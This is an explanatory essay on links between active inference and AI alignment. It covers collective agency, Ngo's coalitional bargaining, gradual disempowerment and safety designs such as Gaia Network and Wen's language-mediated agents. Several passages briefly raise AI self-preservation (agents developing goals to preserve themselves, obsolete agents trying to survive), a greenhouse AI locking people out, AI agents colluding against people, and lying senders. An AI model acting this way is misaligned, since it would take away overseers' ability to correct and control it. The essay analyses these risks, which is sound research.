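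Their abstract says that alignment "emerges endogenously" from the agents' interactions, but in the simulation the researchers assigned the shared target and set γ by hand. They acknowledge assigning the target and expect that shared goals would emerge over a longer period, which they left to future work. The setup therefore nearly guarantees the improvement from goal alignment, because agents reach the shared target more often once they have no other. The theory-of-mind result is more informative because it shows that an agent that senses poorly can compensate by watching one that senses well, although the researchers warn that too much attention to a partner could end with "the blind leading the blind".

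In this model, Kulveit's cult is hard to tell apart from a successful group. Removing members' private goals raises the group's score, and no score falls to reflect the members' loss. An agent's individual performance depends on its distance from the closest target, so it can still score perfectly by reaching a goal the researchers left it with.

### When a group counts as one agent

Later work examines whether the group itself makes inferences. *As One and Many* (2024) makes the general claim that a group that maintains its own Markov blanket can be a larger active inference agent with its own generative model. This would meet two of Kulveit's requirements, since the group and its members would be the same type of object and could still hold different beliefs.

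*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proves one case in which agents make up a larger agent. A spin glass is a model of a magnet in which each particle points up or down and influences others to point the same way or the opposite way. In the paper, each particle is a specially designed active inference agent, and the group as a whole draws samples from a probability distribution that no member represents.

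For example, suppose two agents take turns, and each matches the other with probability 0.73. In the long run they agree 73% of the time. If we hold the first agent at "up", the second is up 73% of the time, which is the conditional probability Bayes' rule gives from their joint distribution. With many agents, an observer could fix some of them as evidence and read the group's conclusion from how often the others are up.

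The paper calls the equivalence "very fragile". Simple changes to the agents' models or to how they interact destroy it. This fragility makes the equivalence weak support for the idea that firms or states infer things this way, since their members differ from one another far more than magnets do.

According to *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026), most research on groups still studies what many active inference agents do together, without treating the group as an agent. Models that treat a swarm as estimating probabilities usually give each member a reduced copy of the group's model. A recent study of flocks instead looks for statistical signs of joint computation, but doesn't identify the model the flock as a whole uses.

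On the alignment side, a reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue suggested a test based on expected utility, in which a group counts as one agent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes its joint choice uniquely best. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin. If both show heads, they pass, because a single agent who wanted two heads would do the same. If both flip, they fail, because all four results are then equally likely and no utility function ranks that mixture above every certain result.

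The two players count as one agent under expected free energy, though not under the other theory. Flipping both coins is the best choice for an agent with a prior preference of ¼ for each result, because it scores zero and every other choice scores at least 0.69, where lower is better.

*A phylogeny of agents* raises a related problem about a firm run entirely by AIs. We can describe the firm as a market, a predictive processing system or a utility maximizer, and it may look aligned under one description and misaligned under another. This is a good reason not to rest a safety claim on a single description. The harm a firm does still doesn't depend on how we describe it, since a firm that poisons a river does so under all three descriptions.

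### How parts might bargain

Few alignment researchers work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* groups Ngo and Kulveit with several organizations in one research agenda and estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work on it full time.

Ngo published the most developed proposal, coalitional agency, in 2025. He considers expected utility maximization and active inference the two best theories of agency so far, but thinks neither works at every scale, from parts of a mind to countries. Active inference appeals to him because it explains how goals and beliefs develop from the same concepts. But he thinks it makes the goals within an agent cooperate too smoothly. It allows strategic dealings between agents, but not bargaining, bluffing or deals among the goals within one agent. Critch had similarly complained that the theory leaves out collective bargaining.

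Ngo's case against utility maximization starts with Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and plan to merge into one agent. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, the merged agent must maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has more weight then gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it and can't strictly prefer to toss a coin, so a tiny bribe could decide the matter.

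One commenter thought this was unfair to utility maximizers. The commenter argued that before the merger, Alice might gladly accept a rule that gives each cake to whoever is easier to supply, since a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake is a good bet for her. Ngo agreed in the ideal case, but replied that in practice both would lie about how easy they were to supply, and the loser would want to break the deal.

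Active inference handles this example better than Ngo says. Suppose the merged agent has a prior preference of 0.5 for "Alice gets the cake" and 0.5 for "Bob gets it". Tossing a coin has a risk of zero, and handing the cake to either of them has a risk of 0.69, so the agent strictly prefers the coin. A preference for lotteries looks odd in a surgeon, but it is useful in an agent that has to settle a dispute. However, the preferences are even only because we set them that way. If Alice had set them, the agent would use the same equation to favour her, and the equation gives Bob no reason to keep the deal after he loses the toss.

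Bargaining also goes wrong when parts can exaggerate. A common way to combine predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose two parts of an agent have equal weight, and one wants a room at 18 °C while the other wants 22 °C. The average is 20 °C. If the second part claims to want 26 °C, the average becomes 22 °C, the temperature it actually wants. The first part then has a reason to exaggerate too.

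Ngo would replace the averaging with methods that reward honesty. The agent's parts would trade in a prediction market to settle its beliefs, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. In the voting system he favours, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The agent would judge a plan by how far its likely outcomes diverge from the result of the vote. This measure is almost the same as the risk term in expected free energy, except that votes replace prior preferences.

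Ngo's proposal is the closest either group has come to joining the two theories, but it is only a sketch and depends on adding what active inference lacks. Ngo says he is confused about how expected free energy works, and he only suspects that it rewards exaggeration. He hopes, but hasn't shown, that bargaining maximizers would end up with something like his modified active inference agent. Voting also doesn't settle whose interests count, since someone has to decide who gets a vote.

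### Institutions that stop needing people

That decision matters most if AIs take over much of the work inside human institutions. Kulveit and colleagues warned about this in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit had outlined the core of the argument to Filan a year earlier. Firms and states now do most of their thinking with human brains, so they have a practical reason to treat people well. If they gradually moved that thinking to AI, they could keep pursuing their goals while individual people lost their bargaining power.

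Kulveit drew an analogy with countries that live off oil or diamonds. Their governments depend less on the work of their citizens, so he expected them to be less democratic on average. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit thought that countries may turn out differently if they build decent institutions before the money arrives.

The argument rests on bargaining power and doesn't depend on active inference being true. One could describe the change using nested blankets without counting it as a loss. A firm that replaced its staff with AIs over ten years could still take orders, make payments and deliver goods across the same boundary. If it met de Vries's three conditions at the start, it could still meet them at the end. A theory that treated the change as a harm would have to give the people in the firm some standing that didn't depend on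 their usefulness to it, and Kulveit is still looking for the mathematics to express that.

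## Safety designs built on active inference, and how they were received

An active inference agent stores what it believes and what it prefers as separate probability distributions, so an engineer can read both before the agent acts, at least in a small program. Most neural networks are harder to read because training spreads what they learn over millions of numbers. Several plans for safe AI start from this difference. The plans differ on who should supply the preferences, and most include little about what would stop an agent whose preferences turned out to be wrong.

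### Machines that send each other beliefs

The white paper by Friston and colleagues describes a network of people, sensors and machines that share beliefs. Each message would carry a probability distribution, the name of the shared variable it concerns, and the place it came from. A working group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was developing standards for such spatial addresses.

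The receiver gives more weight to more confident messages. Suppose two drones estimate the distance to a mast. One reports 10 metres with a variance of 1, and the other reports 16 metres with a variance of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives (10 × 1 + 16 × 0.25) / 1.25, or 11.2 metres.

The network would combine beliefs about many variables using a factor graph, which breaks a large distribution into pieces that each involve only a few variables. Twenty variables with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. But if each variable depends only on the one before it, 1,910 numbers describe the whole distribution, and each piece needs messages only from its neighbours. Messages between machines would work like messages between the pieces inside one machine, so the network could in principle perform a single inference.

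Safety is supposed to come mainly from making the machines' models open to inspection. If a drone hit someone, investigators could look up what probability it had given to a person being there. Friston and colleagues also expect explicit models to make bias easier to find and measure, and expect machines that share models with people to be better at taking those people's point of view.

The weak point is trust, because in the simple case each agent listens to the messages it expects to learn most from, and this does not protect it against a sender that lies. If the second drone falsely claimed a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate would jump to 15.9 metres. An inspector would see the message but would need another way to find out that it was false.

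The white paper, first posted in December 2022 and revised in January 2024, is a plan with a timetable.

| Stage | What the system can do | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Seeks information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of users and other AIs | 2 years |
| Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other AIs | 8 years |

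Friston and colleagues say that the second stage corresponds to what most people call artificial general intelligence. They list its proof of principle as already "established", the third stage's as provisional, and the fourth's as only aspirational. The label for the second stage is hard to accept literally, because a program that plans by predicting what it will learn can meet the description in a tiny maze, while general intelligence usually means competence at a very wide range of tasks.

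### Gaia, from farms to the world economy

Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann proposed a similar idea on LessWrong as a practical route to davidad's Open Agency Architecture. *Gaia Network* (Leventov and Kaufmann, 2023) describes a network like the Web, with models in place of pages. Each node would hold a model of one thing, such as a field or a company, along with its data and any controls it can operate. Several models could cover the same field, and users would choose whichever predicted best. davidad gave feedback on a draft.

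Davidad's plan keeps modelling the world separate from acting on it. In Gaia, each node does both for its own small part of the world, so it quickly tests its model against reality. Gaia also omits the formal proof central to davidad's plan. Leventov and Kaufmann argue that proofs about oversimplified models tend to create false certainty, which is a reasonable worry. But without a proof, they need some other reason to think the network would be safe.

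They suggest that the network could act as a gatekeeper. *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, a follow-up from January 2024, describes this as checking proposed actions against people's preferences and constraints. They also suggest that a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources in secret if much of the economy ran through the network.

Both depend on the network's models being accurate. Leventov and Kaufmann give what they call a heuristic argument that if users can filter out bad contributions, Bayesian updating will bring the models closer to the truth, and that better models will make filtering easier. The network would never delete anything, so users could return to old contributions and weigh them again. Because good filtering and accurate models each depend on the other, the argument explains how a good network might improve but not how a bad one would recover.

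Suppose a buyer of carbon credits wants to know whether a new planting method stores more carbon, and initially considers both answers equally likely. Honest nodes are right 80% of the time. Three of them report that the method doesn't work, while a seller sets up five fake nodes that report that it does. If the buyer treats all eight as honest and independent, the odds are 16 to 1 that the method works. If she recognizes the five as a single source and counts them as one report, the odds are 16 to 1 that it doesn't. Her conclusion therefore depends on her model of whom to trust, and trust models would themselves be part of the network.

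Gaia would also use reductions in free energy as a common unit for valuing knowledge. But people living below a dam would value a reduction in uncertainty about its cracks more than an equal reduction in uncertainty about its colour. Leventov and Kaufmann acknowledge that converting free energy into prices needs more work.

In the first half of 2023, Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn, in which each node is assigned to one piece of land. GPT-4 helped turn scientific papers, field reports and experts' knowledge into a model written as code. The nodes combined the model with satellite images and data from farming projects in Colombia, predicted the state of the land, and in some cases recommended what to do. They also shared what they learned, so the node for a new farm could start from estimates based on other farms and adjust them as its own data came in.

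The pilot shows that the forecasting part can be built, though the post gives no figures on the forecasts' accuracy. It did not test safety, because Digital Gaia had not fully implemented or validated the trust models or the free-energy economics, and the pilot was small and involved willing partners and no rogue AI.

Leventov and Kaufmann acknowledge that Gaia's AI agents might collude against people, and the *Illustrated Primer* calls the mechanisms for preventing this "a research bet". They also acknowledge that paying people to build better agents would create pressure to turn those agents into general AIs, which they count as a possible extra risk compared with davidad's plan.

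### Learning what other people want

An AI could try to learn people's preferences instead of asking them to write them all down. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, first posted in September 2024 and revised in August 2025, is a roadmap for agents that learn the structure of their world, including what other agents believe and want. Learning structure means deciding which variables a model should contain and how they depend on each other, as well as estimating the model's numerical values.

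A Bayesian agent can do this by comparing how probable the data are under each candidate structure. Suppose a care robot is testing whether a man's walks depend on the weather. He walks on four of five dry days and one of five wet ones. One model uses a single unknown probability of walking, and another uses separate unknown probabilities for dry and wet days. If every value of these probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the robot's record has a probability of 1/2,772 under the first model and 1/900 under the second. The evidence therefore favours a link with the weather by about 3 to 1.

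If he had walked on three dry days and two wet ones, the second model would give the record a probability of only 1/3,600. The simpler model would score higher, even though the second can be adjusted to fit slightly better. The method penalizes unnecessary detail without needing a separate penalty.

The robot still doesn't know what the man wants. He may dislike rain, or his daughter may hide his coat when it rains. Both explanations fit the record equally well. The robot could safely test this by offering him a coat on a rainy day and seeing what he does, but some other useful experiments on people could harm them.

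Knowing what someone wants also doesn't give an AI a reason to provide it. The roadmap therefore sketches a mathematical version of Asimov's laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In this version, an agent acts cautiously to limit harm to others. But as described earlier, an AI could reduce this measure of harm by lowering a prisoner's expectations, so an agent that learned perfectly how people think might use that knowledge to change how they think.

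### Preferences written in English

A standard active inference program stores its preferences as a list of numbers. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen of IBM says that such a list may be no easier to read than the inside of a neural network when the task is complicated. Wen proposes having a language model store the preferences as sentences instead.

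Each of his agents would keep four kinds of text, describing how hidden states show up in observations, what its actions do, what it prefers, and what it assumes when it starts a task. An agent solving a visual puzzle might prefer the simplest rule that satisfies every example. People's values would sit at the top of a hierarchy of agents. Each agent would pass preferences down to those below it, which would report their prediction errors back up.

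The language model would also estimate free energy in words. It would reason through two formulas, complexity minus accuracy and divergence plus surprisal, and repeat the process until its two answers agreed. Because the formulas are algebraically equal, comparing them can expose a mistake in the reasoning but not a false assumption. Suppose the rabbit from the earlier example wrongly thinks that a fox is near only 1% of the time. If it hears a rustle and updates by Bayes' rule, both formulas give 1.58, however often a fox is actually near.

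Wen expects the hierarchy to limit failures, because a mistake could spread only if a higher agent approved it, and several agents could check an important decision. If three agents each miss an error one time in ten, independently of one another, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they run on the same language model and share its blind spots, all three might miss it one time in ten.

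Under Wen's plan for self-improvement, when an agent's predictions stop getting better, a higher-level agent would create new agents with different beliefs and preferences. Wen wants the original prompts to contain safety constraints that can't change, but he doesn't explain how these would remain effective while the system rewrote the preferences around them. He also doesn't say whose values should be at the top of the hierarchy.

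The biggest question is whether the agent's sentences would reveal what drives it, since the language model that writes them might act for reasons they leave out. Wen himself worries that Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, could teach it to produce "safe-sounding" answers that have little to do with how it behaves. He thinks active inference gives stronger guarantees because of its mathematics. But the mathematics applies to a program that calculates free energy, and Wen's agents would only describe free energy in words.

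Researchers could test this by changing one written preference and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. If it did, that would show that the written preference affected the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent had no other motives.

Wen also says minimizing surprise makes an agent responsive to correction. That may not hold, since the greenhouse AI described earlier could avoid unwelcome surprises by locking people out. He expects his agents to develop goals such as saving resources and preserving themselves, and he wants researchers to watch how obsolete agents try to survive. He hopes requiring agents to state such goals openly, as extensions of their original preferences, would keep the goals within bounds.

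Wen reports no experiments. He lists problems that could defeat the design, including the resources needed to reason in words and the possibility that language may not be transparent. He proposes to test the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The test would also measure how agents respond to correction during a task and whether they drift from their original constraints.

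### Measuring agency in bits

A regulator who had to decide how to control an AI might first want to know how much of an agent it is. Wilson, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, suggest measuring this with empowerment, a quantity from earlier research on AI:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A_t ; O_{t+1})

Here A is the agent's action, O is what it observes next, and p(a) is a probability distribution over its actions. Empowerment is the greatest number of bits that the agent's actions could carry about its next observation. An agent has zero empowerment if all its actions lead to the same observation.

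They tried the measure on a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. Once the animal enters an arm, it sees the same thing forever. It can also visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Until it does, the two arms are equivalent as far as it knows, so it has only two distinguishable actions.

| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment |
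|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 2 | 1 bit |
| After the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |
| Inside an arm | 1 | 0 bits |

An active inference animal that plans only one step ahead still visits the cue first, because the cue gives it one bit of information. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases an agent's empowerment even if nobody programs the agent to seek empowerment. That might worry an alignment theorist, since control over what happens next is much of what people mean by power. But this animal gains its control by learning, and it gives all of that control up one step later to get the cheese.

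The table also shows a problem with treating empowerment as a measure of agency. The same animal scores 1, then 1.585, then 0 in a single run, so the score depends on its situation at least as much as on the animal itself. A very capable AI in a locked container could score close to zero.

The score also depends on how researchers describe the maze. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that in a standard software version with 24 possible observations, every action leads to a different set of them, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They also note that if they counted only what the animal would actually choose, an animal that always made the best choice would have no empowerment.

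Their advice on governance goes well beyond the experiment. They say that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while highly empowered ones need controls that work through their preferences. But suppose someone locks the arm with the shock after the animal has seen the cue, so that trying the door leaves the animal where it is. The animal now has two distinguishable actions, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The physical constraint has worked on the "high-agency" animal, and it would also work if the animal's preferences were hidden, which is the case that worries people about advanced AI.

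Wilson and colleagues hope to apply the method to AI systems that don't use active inference. In the maze, they set by hand what the animal believed about the effects of its actions. For a large language model, they would have to estimate those beliefs from outside, and the maze doesn't show how well that would work.

### Why developers would switch

The capability evidence offered with these proposals gives developers little reason to switch, and even a safe design does little good if nobody uses it. The white paper concedes that probabilistic models bring "severe computational challenges". Wen says that standard active inference programs have been hard to scale to real environments, and that building their tables of numbers takes expert knowledge. The tables also grow quickly. A program with 1,000 hidden states needs a million transition probabilities for each action, unless its designer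 can break the problem into smaller parts.

Wen chose ARC partly because it tests learning from few examples, which active inference is supposed to do well. But recent reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem step by step, already score highly on the original version of ARC. Wen's design might still be safer than these models, but a high score on those puzzles would no longer distinguish it from them.

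Active inference may have a better opportunity in robotics. De Vries accepts that systems based on language models rival or beat human experts at handling documents and writing software, but he thinks a team of toddlers would probably defeat the humanoid robots that won the RoboCup football tournament in 2025. He argues that active inference suits robots because message passing can respond to data whenever they arrive and can stop early when time or power runs short, so performance should decline gradually instead of collapsing all at once. He illustrates this with a design for a robot football team but gives no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. The weakness of today's robots leaves room for a better method, but it doesn't show that active inference is that method.

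LessWrong's entry on the free-energy principle gives the most favourable summary of the ecosystem idea on the alignment forums. It cites the white paper for the argument that active inference favours explicit and therefore more interpretable beliefs, and adds that building ecosystems of collective intelligence "can be seen as" a solution to alignment. Leventov helped edit the entry, so it is weak evidence that the idea was more widely welcomed.

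Readers were less enthusiastic about Gaia. On LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page, the Gaia post has 22 points, while the four posts listed above it, on davidad's plan and related ideas, have between 80 and 169. Points measure interest and approval on one website, and the comments on *Gaia Network* give more detail on what readers found lacking.

One commenter found the post "very confusing" and asked for concrete examples. The reply listed agents that would recommend reading, manage savings or decide when to store electricity. The commenter answered that people could already build all of these, and asked what Gaia would add. A co-author conceded that joining a network with few models would bring little or no advantage. He preferred to let start-ups build their tools separately and agree on a shared protocol once exchanging information became valuable to them.

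The commenter had tried to read everything the authors linked to, but couldn't think of one story in which Gaia lowered a specific cost for a specific person. Kaufmann, who comments as Kaufmann Nedal, replied with the example of the farms. Donors and buyers of carbon credits invest too little, he wrote, because they can't easily check whether a project has improved the land. An open model would let them see how it produced its estimates, and each new farm would improve those estimates. He said the pilot's users kept asking for a finished version.

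This answers the question about costs well, although the report of eager users comes from the company itself. It supports the safety argument less, because a farmer can benefit from better soil estimates on the first day, while protection against rogue AI requires a large part of the economy to join. Leventov and Kaufmann are counting on ordinary commercial motives to grow the network to that size, but businesses would have reason to value accurate carbon estimates long before anyone had to solve collusion.

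## People who crossed over, and how each side writes

Beren Millidge co-wrote the VERSES white paper on ecosystems of intelligence, but is also one of active inference's best-informed critics. He took up the theory as a doctoral student, decided it added little to reinforcement learning, and moved into AI alignment. Jan Kulveit, Roman Leventov, Jeff Beck and Manuel Baltieri have also brought ideas from one field to the other.

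### A doctorate that ended in doubt

Millidge began his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 2017, and from 2020 he also worked with Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth at Sussex. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), he recalls hoping that the theory would fix some shortcomings of reinforcement learning. At the time, active inference programs could solve only small problems, such as finding a route across a grid, because they relied on tables of probabilities.

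When he replaced the tables with deep neural networks, his agents did about as well as those trained by deep reinforcement learning. But the gain came from the networks, which reinforcement learning already used. He then argued that the two theories differ mainly in how reward enters the mathematics, and that engineers can move algorithms from one to the other. He still found active inference interesting as theory but saw "no particular secret sauce" that would help with practical tasks. He also came to think the neuroscientific evidence for it was weak. He acknowledges that his verdict mainly concerns the literature up to 2021.

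In September 2022 Millidge became head of research at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, where his team studied the inner workings of language models. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, but left after about two months to start Zyphra, an AI company. In August 2026 he was still leading Zyphra's technical teams.

He took two ideas from active inference into alignment. One was the distinction between agents that maximize utility and agents that try to match a desired distribution of outcomes, like the earlier agent that aims for the bad outcome one time in five. The other was the view that many alignment problems come from AIs that are too sure of their goals.

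Suppose an AI runs a farm. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the owners care only about the harvest and a 10% chance that they also care about the river. A heavy dose of fertilizer is worth 10 in the first case and −200 in the second, while a light dose is worth 8 in both. The AI would choose the heavy dose if it ignored the 10% chance, but if it took that chance into account, it would value the heavy dose at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 and choose the light one.

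This is a good argument for giving AIs well-calibrated doubts, but it works only if the AI has thought of the river. Millidge says the prior has to be sensible, and finding a sensible prior over human values is much of the alignment problem. The argument also doesn't depend on active inference, since an expected-utility maximizer can average over possible goals in the same way. Millidge mostly brought a Bayesian way of thinking to alignment, and he could have learned that outside active inference.

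He was one of the critics, with Aguilera, who found that few systems meet the free-energy principle's conditions, but he kept working with his old colleagues. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Ramstead and Friston that set out the principle's physics, and in 2024 he published a study of collective behaviour with Friston and others.

### Kulveit's group in Prague

Kulveit came to active inference from outside neuroscience. He was a physicist who studied phase transitions and networks, and he later worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he also co-founded a project that forecast the course of the Covid-19 pandemic, and he advised several governments.

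Kulveit then founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. He told Filan that much alignment work simplifies the problem to one human and one AI, but he expects a world with many of both. Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists five contributors to this research, with Kulveit as coordinator, and includes active inference among their methods, alongside ecology and information theory. He was still the group's principal investigator in December 2025. He has used active inference mainly as a starting point, such as for models of agents with limited reasoning power, which he called only "vaguely inspired by" it.

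Kulveit also organized a workshop on civilization after artificial general intelligence with David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. Schaeffer attended and wrote it up in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). That December, Kulveit helped organize a similar workshop in San Diego, where Millidge spoke.

In that talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) argued that many competing AIs might develop values that people would recognize. Competition rewards groups that cooperate, and kindness, anger at cheats and a sense of duty help groups do so. But he listed conditions for this, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings between the same agents. This is a reasonable account of how AIs might come to treat each other well. It gives much less reason to expect them to treat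 people well, because people may not remain anywhere near equal to them in power.

Millidge and Kulveit explain the origin of human values similarly but in different vocabularies. Millidge describes people as reinforcement learners with a few innate drives, such as avoiding hunger and pain, who learn most of their values from their culture. Kulveit told Filan that evolution fixes a few predictions, such as a normal body temperature, and the brain learns the rest. Someone who has learned that she wears a sweater at 10 °C predicts that she will be wearing one when she goes out, and that prediction works as a goal.

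In both Millidge's and Kulveit's accounts, evolution supplies a little and experience supplies most of the detail. Someone who knew only one of their vocabularies could easily miss how much they agree. But Millidge keeps rewards separate from what people learn, while in Kulveit's version a learned prediction can itself drive action.

### An advocate on the forums

Roman Leventov describes himself as an independent researcher, blogger and philosopher, and he is a founding member of the consortium behind Gaia. He mainly brought alignment theorists reading lists and definitions. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he cited at least 23 books and papers, 15 of them from 2022 or 2023. He also argued that alignment researchers had neglected modern control theory, and noted that LessWrong had no tag for it.

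His forum posts drew uneven attention. Five of the 20 he published between June 2023 and June 2025 received no comments, including one on how to define agency in active inference. A post arguing that AI romantic partners would harm society received 76 comments.

Leventov published six posts in December 2023 but only one in all of 2025. As of June 2026, his profile still listed active inference as a particular interest, but a comment of his shown beside it was about programs that write software. He said they were capable enough but often went in a direction he didn't want, because he couldn't fully explain in words what good code looked like to him. He expected engineers to take up alignment for this reason. The same difficulty is a problem for designs such as Wen's, which store an agent's preferences as sentences.

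### Visitors from active inference

Jeff Beck has had only brief contact with alignment theorists, mainly in Demski's comments and at the Austin workshop. VoiceRank, a site that summarizes podcasts, says he spent years in computational neuroscience before founding Noumenal Labs. In March 2025 Noumenal Labs shared the paper on moving blankets that he wrote with Ramstead. By March 2026 the company was working on robots. According to Austin Startups' *Noumenal Labs*, people control the robots remotely, which produces data for training them, and the first commercial project is a machine that manages vegetation.

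Beck's test for agency is close to the one Kulveit borrowed from Dennett. In a January interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), he says that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system really plans, and can only ask which model of it is simplest. If a table of responses needs a great many parameters to predict the system's behaviour and a planning model needs only 40, Beck would call the system an agent.

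Beck also has a worry similar to Kulveit's fear that institutions will stop needing people. He is less concerned about rogue superintelligence than about people becoming "reward function selectors", who do little for themselves except approve or reject what AIs produce. But he doesn't seem to have taken a research programme from alignment, and his company's work is ordinary robotics.

Manuel Baltieri has moved further from active inference. He had a project at the University of Sussex that used active inference agents as a model of cognition. According to his *Academic CV*, he spent about two months in 2021 writing code for active inference models at a company called Nested Minds, and then worked on language models that write programs. In the winter of 2022–23 he taught a course in Japan on formal ways to study agency.

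By April 2026, Manuel Baltieri was a chief researcher at Araya, a Japanese company. In his profile on the funding site Manifund, he describes the free-energy principle as part of his past work. His working hypothesis is that a system is an agent only if it models relevant parts of its environment while interacting with it. He also wants to know how a system comes to separate into an agent and an environment. He reached these questions by criticizing Friston's use of Markov blankets, though an alignment theorist could have asked them too.

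### Fellowships

A fellowship can bring people into alignment before they change jobs. Nora Ammann, TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova founded Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). In *Nora Ammann*, Ammann says it aims to help researchers study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence and use what they learn to make AI safe. Active inference fits this aim well, but the programme is much broader. Gabriel Weil, for example, used his fellowship to work on suing AI companies for the risks they create.

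Kulveit told Filan that his group wouldn't have taken on Weil's project. The group employs researchers long-term and keeps to subjects where physics, mathematics and machine learning help. PIBBSS at first took fellows for a fixed period, though it later kept some for longer. Ammann worked half-time for Kulveit's group while building up PIBBSS, and she now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

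It is unclear how much fellowships have helped connect alignment with active inference in particular. Millidge's CV lists no such fellowship, and he moved through a series of ordinary jobs. Leventov could take part with just a forum account.

Hongju Pae, a fellow at the Active Inference Institute, studies how subjectivity might arise in artificial systems and thinks it may be essential for alignment that goes beyond controlling behaviour. The institute's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced a crowdfunding campaign to pay for the next phase of her work. Her programme connects active inference with the goal of alignment, but it need not use any of the alignment theorists' mathematics.

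### Why sympathetic readers struggle with Friston

Many complaints about Friston's writing come from people who want to use his ideas. Critch found it inscrutable in places, and Kulveit criticized the presentation of the original papers while recommending the textbook. In the textbook's preface, Friston says he wasn't allowed to write much of it. A reader who praised Critch's October 2022 post said Friston's style could fairly be called "obscurantist", because he often leaves key terms undefined and gives difficult equations without deriving them. The reader still found the ideas interesting once understood, and had joined one of the Active Inference Institute's textbook groups.

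Part of the difficulty is that Friston's terms come from physics, statistics and psychology, and several have everyday meanings that mislead newcomers. Kulveit calls "fixed priors", for example, "a super unfortunate choice of terminology". A prior is normally a belief that evidence can change, but a fixed prior about body temperature stays the same however cold the body gets, so the animal has to warm itself up.

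Leventov met the same problem when he tried to explain DishBrain. In a comment titled *I don’t get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment?*, a reader challenged his claim that the theory helped. Leventov explained that "belief" was a purely technical term for a probability distribution over several variables. Scott Alexander was confused for a similar reason in 2018, because he found one phrase used for at least four ideas.

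Alignment theorists have their own jargon. In discussing alignment, Millidge's retrospective uses "squiggle maximisers", "goodharting" and a "CEV-like solution" without defining them. Squiggle maximisers are AIs that fill the world with something worthless. Goodharting is pushing a measure so hard that it stops measuring what it should. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A neuroscientist would need these terms explained, just as an alignment theorist needs help with the terms in much of Friston's writing.

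Kulveit says that the theory's untidy state isn't strong evidence that it is wrong. That seems right, but obscure writing makes mistakes harder to find, even when the ideas are good. Clearer papers might have shortened Millidge's search for a sound derivation of expected free energy, which took up a large part of his doctorate. He concluded that the existing derivations were either incorrect or largely assumed what they set out to prove.

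### Review before and after publication

Active inference researchers mostly publish in journals and at conferences, including their own International Workshop on Active Inference. Millidge lists five papers from that workshop, dated between 2020 and 2023. Researchers also debate each other in journals. Aguilera, Millidge and their colleagues posted their critique of the free-energy principle in 2021, and *Physics of Life Reviews* published their reply to other researchers' comments on it in 2023. The same journal published comments on Friston's paper about paths through time, including Pagnoni's *An exciting path ahead* (2023).

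On the forums, Leventov answered Byrnes within days. Comments can change an argument just as quickly. One from Wentworth led Demski to withdraw a post and then narrow its claim. LessWrong users also review older posts, including Demski's on fixed points and Kulveit's dialogue on hierarchical agency.

The obvious complaint about forum posts is that they usually appear before any expert has checked them. Leventov called one section of Byrnes's post "bad philosophy" because it didn't define explicit and implicit prediction or argue for its position, and he asked Byrnes for literature to support it. A journal reviewer might well have asked for the same things. But more references would not have settled the dispute, because Leventov already had five and said he barely understood them.

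Another complaint is that forum authors spend time rediscovering what others already know. Kulveit made it about the essay "Simulators" and similar writing. Critch's diagram of a boundary is a second example. An expert reviewer would probably have pointed out the overlap in both cases, though Critch might never have developed his measures of leakage if he had adopted Friston's version.

Journals miss errors too. The faulty derivations that Millidge describes were in the academic literature. Forum readers can do better. One of them disproved Beck's claim about overlapping blankets, though Beck's later paper with Ramstead repeated it. Either kind of review works only if a knowledgeable reader checks the work closely and the writer takes notice. On a forum, nobody has to reply, and five of Leventov's posts went unanswered.

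The two systems overlap more than these contrasts suggest. Kulveit has published on active inference on LessWrong and at an academic workshop. Millidge's CV lists two Alignment Forum posts among his publications and gives them page numbers, which forum posts don't have.

### Citations in both directions

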